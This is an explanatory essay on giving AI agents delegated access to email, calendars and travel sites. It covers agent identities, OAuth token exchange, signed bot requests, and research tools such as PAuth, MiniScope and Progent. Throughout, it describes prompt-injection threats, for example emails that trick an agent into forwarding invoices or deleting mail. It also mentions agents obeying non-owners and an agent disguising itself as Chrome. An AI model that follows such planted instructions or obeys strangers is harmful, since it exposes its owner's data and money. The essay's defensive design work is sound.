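Microsoft advises companies against giving an agent an ordinary employee account, because its security checks expect human sign-in patterns and an automated review of who still needs access could remove the agent by mistake. It offers an "agent identity" instead, with an optional user account for systems that require one, such as the mail server. One of Microsoft's examples is an AI sales representative with a mailbox, an entry in the company's address list and a human manager in the organisation chart. Each agent identity is also supposed to have a human sponsor, who for Maya's agent would have to be Maya. The sponsor answers for the agent and decides how long it should exist.

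An agent identity has no password. It gets its tokens through a "blueprint", a template that holds the credentials for every agent a company makes from it. Someone who compromises those credentials may affect all of the blueprint's agents (Compass Security, 2026). Separate identities show which agent did what, but they don't limit a break-in to one agent if the agents share a credential. Maya would have the same weakness if she opened a mailbox for each job and connected all of them to the same agent company.

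### What Google offers

Google has tried two of the arrangements under the same product name. CC, an experimental assistant that Google (2025) introduced in December, connected directly to the user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive and emailed her a briefing every morning. *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) announced a version that has its own Google account instead. According to Engadget's *Google's revamped CC is an AI agent for families and groups*, up to six family members can send it single emails or choose senders whose mail it should always receive. They can also share individual files or a Drive folder with it, but it can't search their inboxes.

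Early testers had asked for a version that could help a whole household, so the change isn't evidence that Google found the old design unsafe. But it does make a separate agent account available to people who would never set one up themselves, provided they are adults in the United States and are admitted from a waitlist.

ETV Bharat's *Google Labs Launches CC, An AI Agent Built To Help Families* (2026) reports that CC deals only with confirmed members of the group. It therefore couldn't do Maya's second job, writing to a client about Thursday. The same limit should stop strangers from giving it orders directly, but a stranger's text can still reach it when, for example, a parent forwards an email from a swimming club.

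Google is also building an agent that works more like a human assistant. It can work for one person or as a member of a team, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026). As a team member, it can have its own address, calendar, storage and entry in the company directory, and its actions appear under its own name, according to Wprost's *Gemini pracuje jak kolega z zespołu. Google pokazuje agenta AI dla firm*. It was still in closed testing at its launch in October. Google planned to offer it to businesses first and to ordinary users later, but ordinary users may not get a separate account for the agent.

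Employees can already build smaller automations, called flows, in Workspace, Google's service for organisations. A new flow runs under its owner's identity but with only the privileges it needs, according to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026). By default, other people see the flow's name with the owner's details on what the flow does, but an administrator can choose to show the owner's name instead. An agent can therefore work inside its owner's account while its actions appear under its own name. Google doesn't seem to offer this for an outside agent in a personal mailbox, apart from the "via" label for delegates.

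Outside agents will become easier to recognise. In November, Google announced that outside agents connecting to Workspace must use OAuth client IDs reserved for agents, so that administrators and users can tell them from ordinary applications (Help Net Security, *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents*, 2026). They must also connect through new Google interfaces, with enforcement due to start on 1 February 2027. Google's stated reason is that the older interfaces suited "human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*).

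With this change, the log for an OAuth grant should show that an agent had been at work. Administrators can already get such records, and Google plans to let users see an agent's history themselves, according to Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026). Enforcement may be milder than it sounds, though. Gerke reports in *Google zieht die Zügel an* that agents that keep using the old interfaces will only face the free tier's usage limits. The rules also don't cover an agent that works in Maya's logged-in browser. And since the announcement concerns Workspace, it is unclear how much of it will apply to a personal Gmail account.

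### Opening a mailbox for the agent

None of this gives Maya a consumer account meant for another company's agent, but she can probably open a second Gmail account and let the agent use it. Plenty of people keep more than one address, and Google's Gmail policies are aimed at practices such as using several accounts to get around limits or creating accounts by automated means. She should therefore sign up herself rather than have the agent do it. She would remain the account holder and would presumably have to answer for any spam the agent sent.

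If the owner signs up herself, she also completes the checks meant to exclude bots, such as a CAPTCHA or a code sent to a phone. But the agent could face similar checks whenever it logs in. An OAuth grant on the second account avoids them. Gmail's broad scopes matter less there because the mailbox contains only what people have sent to the agent.

The agent's account should use Maya's own mailbox as its recovery address, so that she can take the account back if something goes wrong. She should never use the agent's mailbox as the recovery address for her own accounts, such as her main account or the travel site, because anyone who fooled the agent could then use the recovery links to get into them.

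Some companies supply mailboxes built for agents. Nylas lets a developer create one with a single command, without the usual sign-up checks. According to de Mello's *Agent Account vs Delegated OAuth*, the mailbox starts empty and sends from its own address. The developer can set rules for outgoing mail, or delete the account with another command. Maya would be more likely to get such a mailbox from her agent's maker than to create one herself, and the maker would then control it. She should ask who else can read it and what happens to her messages when she leaves.

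Deleting an agent's mailbox also doesn't undo everything. De Mello claims there is nothing to clean up afterwards because the agent never held a user's mail, but that stops being true once Maya forwards it some mail. The agent's maker may have kept copies, and the people the agent wrote to will still have its replies.

### Objections to a separate mailbox

An agent with its own mailbox lacks the context in its owner's old mail. If someone writes "Same place as last time?", the agent can't answer without Maya's earlier messages. It might also offer a Thursday meeting to a client she has been avoiding for months. She can explain these things when she forwards a message, but then she does much of the work herself. If she forwards old threads as background, the agent starts to accumulate the mail she meant to keep from it.

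Haldar objects to service accounts for personal agents on related grounds. He thinks they suit programs that belong to nobody, such as a scheduled job on a server, while a personal agent works for one person on that person's data. He would keep the owner's name on every action and add a mark showing that an agent carried it out. This seems right for work that has to happen inside Maya's mailbox, but less convincing for writing to other people, since human assistants often use their own addresses and it is usually clear whom they work for.

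A client who writes to Maya and gets a reply from an address he has never seen still has good reason to suspect a scam. If her clients get used to such replies, a fraudster who claims to be her agent will fool them more easily. Mail from a new address may also be more likely to land in spam. Maya can prevent most of this by introducing the agent from her own address, but she has to do it for each new person.

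The objection that worries me most is that a new mailbox lets strangers write directly to the agent. Maya might notice messages sent to her own address, but she won't see those sent to the agent's unless she checks. The agent may also receive her instructions at that address, so an attacker can pretend to be her. DMARC should catch many messages that forge her exact address, but it won't catch one from a similar address with "Maya" as the display name. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners and didn't pretend to be.

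The agent's software could accept instructions only from Maya's verified address, and other mail only in conversations she has added it to. If the maker doesn't offer this, she could set a filter in the agent's mailbox to delete mail from anyone not on a list, though she would have to update the list for each new client. Nylas tells its customers to restrict recipients and keep logs before an agent's account sends anything, because the account is an identity "no human watches". A mailbox that Maya opens for her agent and then forgets would also go unwatched.

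Despite these objections, her own mailbox is no safer for the agent to use. Strangers can write to her there too, and the agent could give away far more. But the objections do show that a separate mailbox needs upkeep, which is easy to underestimate when opening one takes five minutes.

### An arrangement for each job

An OAuth grant is the best choice for the newsletters. Maya wants them organised in her own mailbox, and an agent can't do that from an outside mailbox. Forwarding them would also require a filter that recognises newsletters, and the same filter could file them. If the agent only suggests filters for Maya to create, she can revoke the grant the same day. Making the agent a delegate would expose all her mail for the least important job on her list.

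If she only wants a weekly summary of the newsletters, she could instead subscribe to them from the agent's mailbox, which would keep them separate from her private mail. A hostile newsletter could still spoil the summary, but the mailbox would contain little worth stealing.

I would give the agent its own mailbox for the requests to meet. When a client asks about Thursday, Maya can reply from her own address, copy the agent in, and say that her AI assistant will find a time. The client then knows what the new address is, and the agent sees that conversation and none of her other mail. The agent also needs to know when she is free. Because it has its own account, Maya can share her Google Calendar with that account so that it sees only when she is busy, without giving the agent any grant on her own account.

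The agent can then send a calendar invitation to both people, and Maya can decline it if the agent misunderstood. A stranger who tricked the agent might learn when she is free next month, or get it to write something foolish under its own name. That would be embarrassing, but much less serious than losing her mailbox.

The drawback is that Maya has to read each request and add the agent before it can act. She could tell a few regular clients to expect replies from the agent, then set a filter to forward their mail to it automatically. For everyone else, the delay seems acceptable because few people who ask for a meeting need an answer overnight.

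If the replies must come from Maya's own address, she can make the agent a delegate or give it an OAuth grant to send as her. The delegate's "via" label makes it clearer to recipients who sent the reply, but delegation exposes her whole mailbox. A safer compromise is for Maya to grant the agent gmail.readonly without web browsing and paste its replies into Gmail herself. The agent can still read all her mail, so this makes sense only if the old messages improve its answers.

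For the hotel, the simplest option is still for the agent to search without a login and Maya to book. If she wants the agent to make the booking, she could open a second travel account under the agent's address. That account wouldn't contain her past trips, points or passport details, so a hijacker who reset its password would find very little in it.

She would first have to check that the site allows a second account, and the reservation would still need to be in her own name because she is the one checking in. She would probably earn no loyalty points. The agent would also need a way to pay, and her ordinary credit card is as easy to misuse in a new account as in the old one.

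## Credentials that name both the owner and the agent

A separate account keeps the agent's actions apart from Maya's, but an agent that files newsletters has to work in her mailbox. There, the mail service can tell the agent from Maya only if each request names both. OAuth has had a standard way to do this since 2020, when Jones and colleagues defined token exchange, but Gmail doesn't seem to offer it to outside agents.

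### Trading two tokens for one

An access token can be a random string that only the company that issued it can interpret, or a JSON Web Token, which is a short list of named entries, called claims, with the issuer's digital signature. Any service that has the issuer's public key can read the claims and check that nobody has changed them.

Suppose Maya's mail service accepted tokens of this kind, and she wanted the agent to answer requests to meet. The exchange would run like this:

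1. **Two tokens.** The agent's software starts with a "subject token", which represents Maya, and an "actor token", which represents the agent. The standard doesn't specify how it gets them.
2. **Request.** The software sends both to the authorization server and asks for a new token. It can name the service where it will use the token and the scopes it wants. It should also prove its own identity, because otherwise anyone who stole Maya's token could trade it for others.
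3. **Check.** The server validates both tokens. Maya's may include a claim called "may_act", which names a party that is allowed to act for her, and the server can use it to turn away anyone else.
4. **Issue.** The server issues the new token. Its own policy determines whether the token names both parties. If the software sent only Maya's token, delegation is impossible and the new token can only impersonate her.
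5. **Use.** The agent attaches the new token to its requests to the mail service.

The new token might contain these claims (the names are invented):

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.mail.example",
  "aud": "https://mail.example",
  "sub": "maya@mail.example",
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send",
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "act": {
    "sub": "scheduler-42@agents.example"
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) identifies the owner, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. The other claims give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the permissions, and the expiry time (10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, written as seconds since 1970). An ordinary token for the same job could be the same but without the "act" claim, and the mail service would then treat every request as Maya's.

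The claim lets the service log the agent's name beside Maya's. If a client got two contradictory replies about Thursday, she could then look up which of them she had written. South (2025) complains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that services often log an agent's actions exactly as they would the user's own.

The service can also set separate limits. It might let the agent send 20 messages a day without affecting Maya's usual allowance. It can also refuse the agent sensitive actions that it allows her. For example, it could reject any request to create a filter if the token contains "act", or hide password-reset messages from agents while still showing them to Maya. The service would sometimes fail to recognise a reset message, but the rule would still reduce the worst danger of letting an agent read her mail.

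Google already knows which application holds an ordinary OAuth token, so it could apply such rules to some extent today. But an application isn't the same as an agent. The client ID might belong to the mail program on Maya's phone, in which case she is probably typing the messages herself. Or it might belong to a company that runs one agent for her newsletters and another for her meetings. Both agents would share the client ID, but they could have different names under "act".

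### Asking the owner to approve a named agent

Token exchange usually takes place between servers, and it has no step where Maya sees the agent's name or is asked for her consent. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), who work at the identity-software company WSO2, tried to address this in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a draft that adds two parameters to the ordinary OAuth grant.

The first, "requested_actor", contains the agent's identifier and goes into the link that sends Maya's browser to the authorization server. The server checks that it recognises the agent. The consent screen should then show her the application, the agent and the scopes. If she agrees, the server issues an authorization code tied to her, the application and that agent. To exchange the code for an access token, the application must also send an "actor_token", which proves the agent's identity. The server checks that this token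 belongs to the agent Maya approved. The access token names her under "sub", the application under "azp" and the agent under "act".

The mail service can also start this process. If the agent tries to send a message with a read-only token, the service can refuse and list the missing scope. The application then sends Maya back to the consent screen. She can judge the request better at that point, when the agent has something to send, than on the day she installed it. However, the agent can't get her approval this way while she is asleep.

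The draft doesn't explain how an agent gets its actor token or keeps it safe, though the whole design depends on both. It also requires only that an agent's identifier be unique within the system. The agent in the draft's sample token is called "actor-finance-v1". If Maya saw that name on a consent screen, she would learn very little about who made the agent or what it does.

This draft has no standing at the IETF. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. Senarath and Dissanayaka last revised theirs in August 2025, and it expired as an individual submission in February 2026. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), which proposed a rival extension for agents, expired in April.

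In a later individual draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent the agent across different kinds of token. Another, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), combines several OAuth extensions, including one for evidence that the user consented. A mail service that wants to name agents in its tokens can therefore use an established standard for the "act" claim, but there are only unfinished proposals for the consent screen.

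According to WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID already adds claims to tokens so that a service can tell when an agent is calling. These claims are Microsoft's own, so they work well among its products but do little to help Maya's agent elsewhere.

### Who vouches for the delegation

In both designs, the authorization server issues the credential, and every service that receives it has to trust that server. This is easy for Maya's mail service because the same company runs the authorization server. But a travel site may have no relationship with the server that issued the credential for a stranger's agent.

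In January 2025, South and seven co-authors proposed a different arrangement in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Their agent carries three tokens. An identity provider issues one that identifies the user, and another describes the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do. The travel site could then check that Maya herself had authorised this agent, even if it had never dealt with the agent's maker. The drawback is that she would need a signing key. Her phone or browser could presumably store it, but a thief might steal it.

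| | Who issues it | What it states | Who must check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The authorization server, in return for existing tokens | The owner, usually the scopes and, if the server's policy provides for it, the agent | The service that receives the token |
| On-behalf-of draft | The authorization server, after the owner approves a named agent | The owner, the application, the agent and the scopes | The server compares the agent with the one the owner approved, and the service checks the token |
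| Delegation token | The owner | Which owner has authorised which agent, and what the agent may do | Any service the agent uses |

The OpenID Foundation's paper appeared nine months later with South as its lead editor. It argues that delegation should replace impersonation, but it doesn't define its own credential. Its model is a token with two identities, like the one in the WSO2 draft. This isn't quite an independent endorsement, because Dissanayaka contributed to the paper.

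South thinks OAuth already works well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and the user is present. South is more worried about other settings, and about vendors building identity systems that don't work together. South also points out that OAuth serves individual users, and that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a group, such as Google's family agent, CC. If CC moves a family dinner because one parent asked, a token with a single "sub" can name that parent, but not the other people whose plans changed.

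### When the agent hands work to a second agent

Maya's agent might pass her hotel booking to another company's agent that specialises in hotels. Jones and colleagues allow for this by letting one "act" claim contain another:

```
"sub": "maya@mail.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "hotel-agent@rooms.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "scheduler-42@agents.example"
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the agent that is acting now, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed it the job, which gives an investigator a useful trail. But under the standard, services are to consider only the current agent and the token's main claims when they decide whether to allow a request. Earlier agents are "informational only", so a travel site that distrusts the scheduler isn't supposed to refuse the request for that reason. This keeps the decision simple, but a hostile instruction is most likely to have entered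 through the scheduler, because it reads strangers' email.

In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain from one exchange to the next, so one company's server might keep the whole history while another keeps only the last entry. Their draft offers six versions of a chain, which differ partly in how much of it a service can see. A full history makes a mistake easier to trace, but it also lets every company along the way see which other agents Maya uses.

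Even a complete history wouldn't limit what the second agent can do. South wants each agent in a chain to get narrower permissions than the one before, and the service at the end to be able to verify the chain back to the user. A server can enforce this at each handover through token exchange, which adds some delay. But the first agent has to predict which permissions the second will need, and it may not be able to. If it requests too few, the booking stalls, so it has a reason to request too many. When the second agent belongs to another company, the two companies must also agree on what the permissions mean.

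Withdrawing access is even harder, because exchanging one token for another doesn't create a lasting link between them. If Maya cancels the scheduler's access, the hotel agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the companies have arranged to tell each other about cancellations. Short token lifetimes limit the damage. In one of the standard's examples, a token for a call to another server lasts one minute.

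Some handovers wouldn't appear in a token. The scheduler could give its own token to the hotel agent, and the log would still name the scheduler. It could also pass along information without any credential, as Shane Mac's agents seem to have done when one could read his bank balances and the other could post to Slack. A token for the Slack post could have accurately named Mac and his "Chief of Staff" without showing that the text came from his bank.

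### Signed requests from browsers

The travel site has no authorization server that would issue such a token for Maya's agent, which has only her session cookie. For this case, engineers at Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, and at other companies have been developing Web Bot Auth. It lets the company behind an agent sign the agent's web requests. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current version:

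1. **Keys.** The company creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address it controls.
2. **Signature.** For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a few details, including the travel site's domain and an expiry time. It also sends the address of the public key.
3. **Check.** The travel site fetches the public key, keeps a copy for later, and checks the signature. An impostor can copy the address but can't produce a valid signature.

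When the agent presses "Book", the request contains both Maya's cookie and the company's signature. These resemble "sub" and "act", but nothing ties them together. The signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the company's key, but doesn't show that Maya authorised it. Meunier and Major say that their protocol doesn't define authorization or delegation, and that a valid signature doesn't prove that an agent is benign. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, excludes authentication of the end user from the group's work.

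The draft requires a signature to cover the site's domain but not the page, the action or the contents of a form, though agents can sign more of the request. Anyone who saw a signature with only this minimum coverage could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired, but they would still need Maya's cookie to get into her account. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

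Signing also works better for some agents than others. A company can guard a private key on its own servers, but if it shipped the key inside every copy of a browser, somebody would extract it. An agent on Maya's own computer would probably have to fetch each signature from its maker. So the agents that can sign most easily are the ones in data centres, whose makers have less protection from the August ruling in Amazon's case. Perplexity's Comet doesn't run in a data centre, and Amazon complained that it presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, as Srinivasan (2026) explains in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*.

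### Who accepts signed agents in late 2026

Companies that handle traffic between websites and their visitors do most of the checking. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a class of "signed agents", which are directed by end users and must sign their requests and follow Cloudflare's policy. AWS (2025) announced in November that its web firewall would automatically let verified agents through. Vercel, a web-hosting company, says it now lets ChatGPT's agent past its bot protection because the agent signs its requests.

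Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* describes a more neutral service. Akamai checks the signature, then leaves each customer to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent, so a site can block an agent even after its identity has been verified. CHEQ, a vendor, reports that Shopify rewards signed agents with higher rate limits and access to certain actions.

Agent makers have been slower. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, and recommends that websites keep using older checks such as IP addresses. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bot-detection company DataDome found that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October. Amazon had blocked Muse a few weeks earlier, though the timing alone doesn't show that this prompted the change.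 Meta was still signing few of Muse's requests at the end of October.

The standard is late. The IETF group planned to submit its specifications for approval in April 2026, but the first version of its current draft dates from September. Companies that already support the standard may have to update their software, since the format for naming the signer has changed once and some software still uses the old format.

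A signature also identifies a company that may have millions of users. If one user's agent makes hundreds of fake bookings on a travel site, the site might have to block the other users' agents too. In *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, Rijo (2026) reports in November on a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code computed from other data, so the ID presumably distinguishes users without revealing their names.

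Such a code would bring browser agents closer to a token with two identities. It could also help a site track the same person across visits, even when she hasn't logged in. Meunier and Major warn against signing keys tied to individuals for much this reason. South sees a general conflict, since the records that let people trace an agent's actions also let companies profile its user. This matters less for a booking, where the site already has Maya's name, than for an idle search.

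### What the agent's name can't do

Naming the agent doesn't restrain it. If a stranger's email tricks Maya's agent into forwarding her invoices, the service will still send them, but it will log the agent's name. Maya can then use the log to show that she didn't write the message, find whatever else the agent sent that day, and take the evidence to the agent's maker. But such records also show that she authorised the agent. If the agent books the wrong dates, the travel site could cite its record when it refuses a refund.

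The agent's name is also useless if the service doesn't read it. A service that doesn't support the "act" claim will normally ignore it and treat the request as Maya's. Another might log the agent but never show her the log. Adding the name to a token is easier than building the separate limits and refusals that would make it useful, and the service has to pay for those. Fraud and excessive traffic give it some reason to do so. Cloudflare argues that websites bear most of the costs of agents, but it also sells websites tools to deal with agents.

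A service that does read the name can use it to discriminate against agents in general, or against its competitors' agents. Amazon would no doubt have found a reliable label on Comet useful. Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature proves nothing about the sender and that their protocol gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. But they leave the decision to the website's operator, and the operator of a busy site could easily decide to block all unsigned requests.

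South calls this possibility a "two-tiered web", where identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. That might be acceptable if any well-behaved agent could get into the upper tier. A large company can publish a key and negotiate with Cloudflare. But if Maya ran an agent on her own computer, she would need a web address for its key, and websites would still have to decide whether to trust a name they had never seen.

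In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a way for websites to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones, and to limit how many requests bots make, without tying a request to a particular sender. Sites would find it harder to favour one company's agent over another's, but they would lose the accountability that "act" provides. This approach would suit Maya's agent while it compares hotels, but once the agent is about to charge her card, the travel site has a good reason to identify the sender.

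## Limiting the agent to one task

Suppose Maya's bank caps her agent's payments at $500, and she tells the agent to pay someone $100. As Sharma and colleagues point out, the cap doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499, but it wouldn't prevent that payment. The bank sets one cap in advance for all tasks, while an instruction covers a single task and may depend on facts that nobody has looked up yet. A token that names both Maya and the agent doesn't solve this, because the bank still can't tell how much she told the agent to pay.

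Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, lets an application ask for permission to pay a specific amount to a specific person. This works for one payment, but Sharma and colleagues object that a six-step errand would need six such permissions, each with its values known beforehand, so Maya would end up approving every step. Researchers have looked for ways to keep an agent to its task without asking her so often.

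### Checking a payment against the owner's words

Sharma and colleagues built a system, PAuth, in which each service compares the agent's requests with what the user wrote. In their main example, a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. PAuth handles this as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks. The agent can't alter the text without invalidating the signature.
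2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program. The bank never runs this program.
3. Ordinary software extracts from the program a "slice", which describes the request that the bank should expect. Chase's slice requires that the money go to the user's Citi account, that the amount be a quarter of the balance Citi reports, and that this balance exceed $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which also records the request that produced the number.
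5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, divides 1,200 by four and makes the payment. If the agent had asked for $301, or named another recipient, Chase would have stopped and asked the user.

The user never has to approve the figure of $300, which she didn't know when she wrote the request.

In the experiment, PAuth stopped every improper request and let all 100 ordinary tasks through without asking the user anything. But the researchers had first rewritten the vague tasks. With the original wording, only 71 went through. PAuth asked the user about the other 29 because they left out a detail, such as the time for a reminder, or told the agent to follow instructions stored somewhere else. Asking is the right response in these cases, but people often make requests this vague.

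PAuth depends on the service's model translating the task correctly. Four models translated every task they were tested on correctly, at an average cost of $0.002 to $0.038 per task for each service. Sharma and colleagues argue that even a bad translation would rarely let a wrong payment through, because the wrong slice would have to match the wrong payment by chance. This is convincing when an attacker supplies his own account number, but less so when the task's wording is easy to misread, because the agent and the bank's model may misread it in the same way and the wrong payment would then pass the check.

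The services also have to see the whole task. If Maya wrote "book a hotel near the clinic and pay from my savings", the bank would read about the clinic.

PAuth seems better suited to payments than to messages. It treats anything a language model writes during the task as an unpredictable value, which no actual value can match. If the agent wrote replies to clients, the mail service would presumably have to ask Maya about each one.

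### Choosing the smallest set of permissions

PAuth needs services to change their software, or a trusted intermediary to do the checking for them. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe something less precise that works with the scopes services already offer. Their program stands between the agent and the user's accounts. Before the agent acts, it submits a plan, such as "list messages, read one, send a reply". MiniScope looks up which scopes permit each operation and chooses the cheapest combination that covers the plan:

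minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), where x(v) is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't,

on condition that at least one chosen scope permits each operation in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately doesn't always give the best total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorized in more than one way.

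If the plan needs a permission that the agent lacks, MiniScope prompts the user for it. In one example, the user asks the agent to answer an email about next week's event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. To follow that instruction, the agent would have to submit a new plan, and the user would see a request for permission to send and delete mail when she had asked only for a reply.

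To test the idea, the researchers had a language model invent requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack. They then asked other models to choose the scopes directly. Commercial models from 2025 found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases, and open models in 20–34%. Newer models would probably do better, but a short calculation finds the smallest set every time and added only 1–6% to the running time.

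They also applied the calculation to real products. In late 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 operations, though its advertised features needed only 32. The extra scopes let it change and delete mail, while the interface offered only reading. Claude's Gmail connector requested only the scopes it needed, but its Google Drive connector included an optional scope for changing and deleting files. Both companies may have corrected these scopes since then.

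MiniScope's weak point is that it measures a permission's power by the number of operations it allows. Google Calendar has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events in general. MiniScope ranks the public one as more powerful because Google accepts it for more operations, even though it reveals less. Permission to send mail would also rank low, since sending is a single operation. Zhu and colleagues say developers can substitute another measure, but someone then has to decide how much worse it is to send a message than to read one.

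There may not be a single smallest set of permissions either. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its answer is unique. For example, an agent could file Maya's newsletters itself with gmail.modify, or set up filters to file them with gmail.labels and gmail.settings.basic. Neither option includes all the powers of the other, so the better one depends on which risks worry her more.

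MiniScope also can't prevent misuse within a scope, such as a message to the wrong person.

### Checking every call

When an agent uses a service through a programming interface, it makes tool calls, each with a name, such as send_email, and arguments, such as the recipient and the text. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks both against a list of rules before the call runs. A rule might allow send_email only when the recipient is a particular person. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent, so that it can continue with the rest of the task.

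Writing such rules by hand would usually take longer than doing the errand itself. Progent has a language model write them from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model can propose changes as the agent gets more information. For instance, if the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model can narrow the rule for Slack messages to that recipient.

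Since a stranger's email might fool this model too, Progent compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. A solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that breaks this rule. If it finds none, Progent adopts the new policy automatically. Otherwise, the change widens the agent's powers and needs approval. A fooled model can therefore ask for more access but can't grant it silently.

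Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in material such as emails and web pages, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent.

In both of these tests, the researchers had Progent approve every widening automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low figures are therefore evidence that the model writes good rules, but only weak evidence about the solver. When the first set of rules was left unchanged, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and none did when a person reviewed the rules and each widening. Only 6% of the changes were widenings, which limited the reviewer's work.

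Even 1% isn't negligible for a mailbox that anyone can write to, and the attacks tested were mostly stock ones, not adapted to Maya's rules. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the task. If a hotel's description persuaded the agent to choose that hotel over a better one, the booking would look just like the one Maya wanted. Progent also handles only text, so it can't check an agent that clicks on pictures of buttons.

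### Limits on a browser's requests

This last gap matters for the travel site, where the agent has no tool calls and Maya can give it only her session. A click at the same point on the screen might book a room on one page and cancel a trip on the next, so software enforcing a rule about clicks would have to interpret every page.

*ceLLMate* (2025) limits the HTTP requests that the agent's clicks produce. Whatever the agent clicks to make a booking, its browser must send the site a request, and that request has a more definite meaning than the click. ceLLMate generates a policy for the user's task, attaches it to a browser session used only by the agent, then intercepts each request and applies the policy. The agent needs no changes.

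Maya's policy could allow searches and one booking at a chosen hotel on her dates. It could block requests that cancel trips, change her email address or open the page that shows her passport details. This would limit the agent much as scopes would if the site offered them.

However, someone has to know what each request does. Zhou and Zhang note that controls of this kind are only as precise as the match between the restrictions and the requests. A travel site can rename its requests without notice. A booking request might also contain a room code but no price, because the site keeps the price on its own server. Enforcing a $300 limit would then require another source, such as the page that showed the offer. The site could publish a guide to its requests, but a company that wants to keep agents out has little reason to do so.

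### Keeping the credential away from the agent

In all these systems, an agent that holds Maya's token or cookie may be able to bypass the checks and contact the service directly. MiniScope therefore gives the agent a temporary token that works only with MiniScope, and attaches the real credential to a call after it passes the checks.

SUDP, a design in Zhou and Zhang's survey, ties the credential to a single approved operation. The agent describes the operation in a standard form, for example "book one double room at this hotel, 12 to 14 March, $240", and Maya approves the description. A separate program, the custodian, holds her credentials. It checks that the approval is valid and carries out the matching operation itself.

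Someone who hijacked the agent would find no password or cookie to steal and couldn't reuse Maya's approval for a different room, but might still get the agent to propose a bad booking that she then approves. The description also has to include everything that matters, because if it left out the cancellation terms, she could approve a non-refundable room without knowing. The custodian needs better protection than the agent ever did, because it may hold the credentials for all her accounts.

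Sometimes an agent has to pass part of its power to another agent, as when Maya's scheduler asks a hotel agent to make the booking. Macaroons, a kind of token that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues proposed in 2014, let the holder narrow a credential without going back to the service that issued it. The holder adds conditions, known as caveats, and the service honours the token only if all of them are true. The protection comes from a chain of codes:

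```
s0 = HMAC(service's secret key, token's identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount is at most $300")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "expires on Friday")
```

HMAC computes a short code from a key and a text, and nobody can practically work out the key from the code. The scheduler holds the token with s1. It can add the Friday deadline and compute s2 from s1 and the deadline, then pass the token to the hotel agent with s2 but not s1. The hotel agent can add further conditions, but it can't remove the deadline because it would need s1, which it can't work out from s2. The service knows the secret key, so it can recompute the whole chain and check every condition.

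*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) calls this kind of narrowing attenuation. But a caveat is a fixed limit. It can cap the price at $300, but it can't express "the amount Maya asked for" if that amount depends on something the agent hasn't looked up yet.

### A policy for Maya's meeting replies

Suppose Maya wants the agent to answer requests to meet from her own address. She gives a checking program a Gmail grant with gmail.readonly and gmail.send, and the agent can reach her mail only through that program. A short policy might be:

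```
read_message
    allow if the sender is in Maya's contacts
    and the message passes the DMARC check

send_reply
    allow if it answers a message the agent may read
    and the only recipient is that message's sender
    and it has no attachments
    and fewer than 10 replies have gone out today

anything else
    refuse
```

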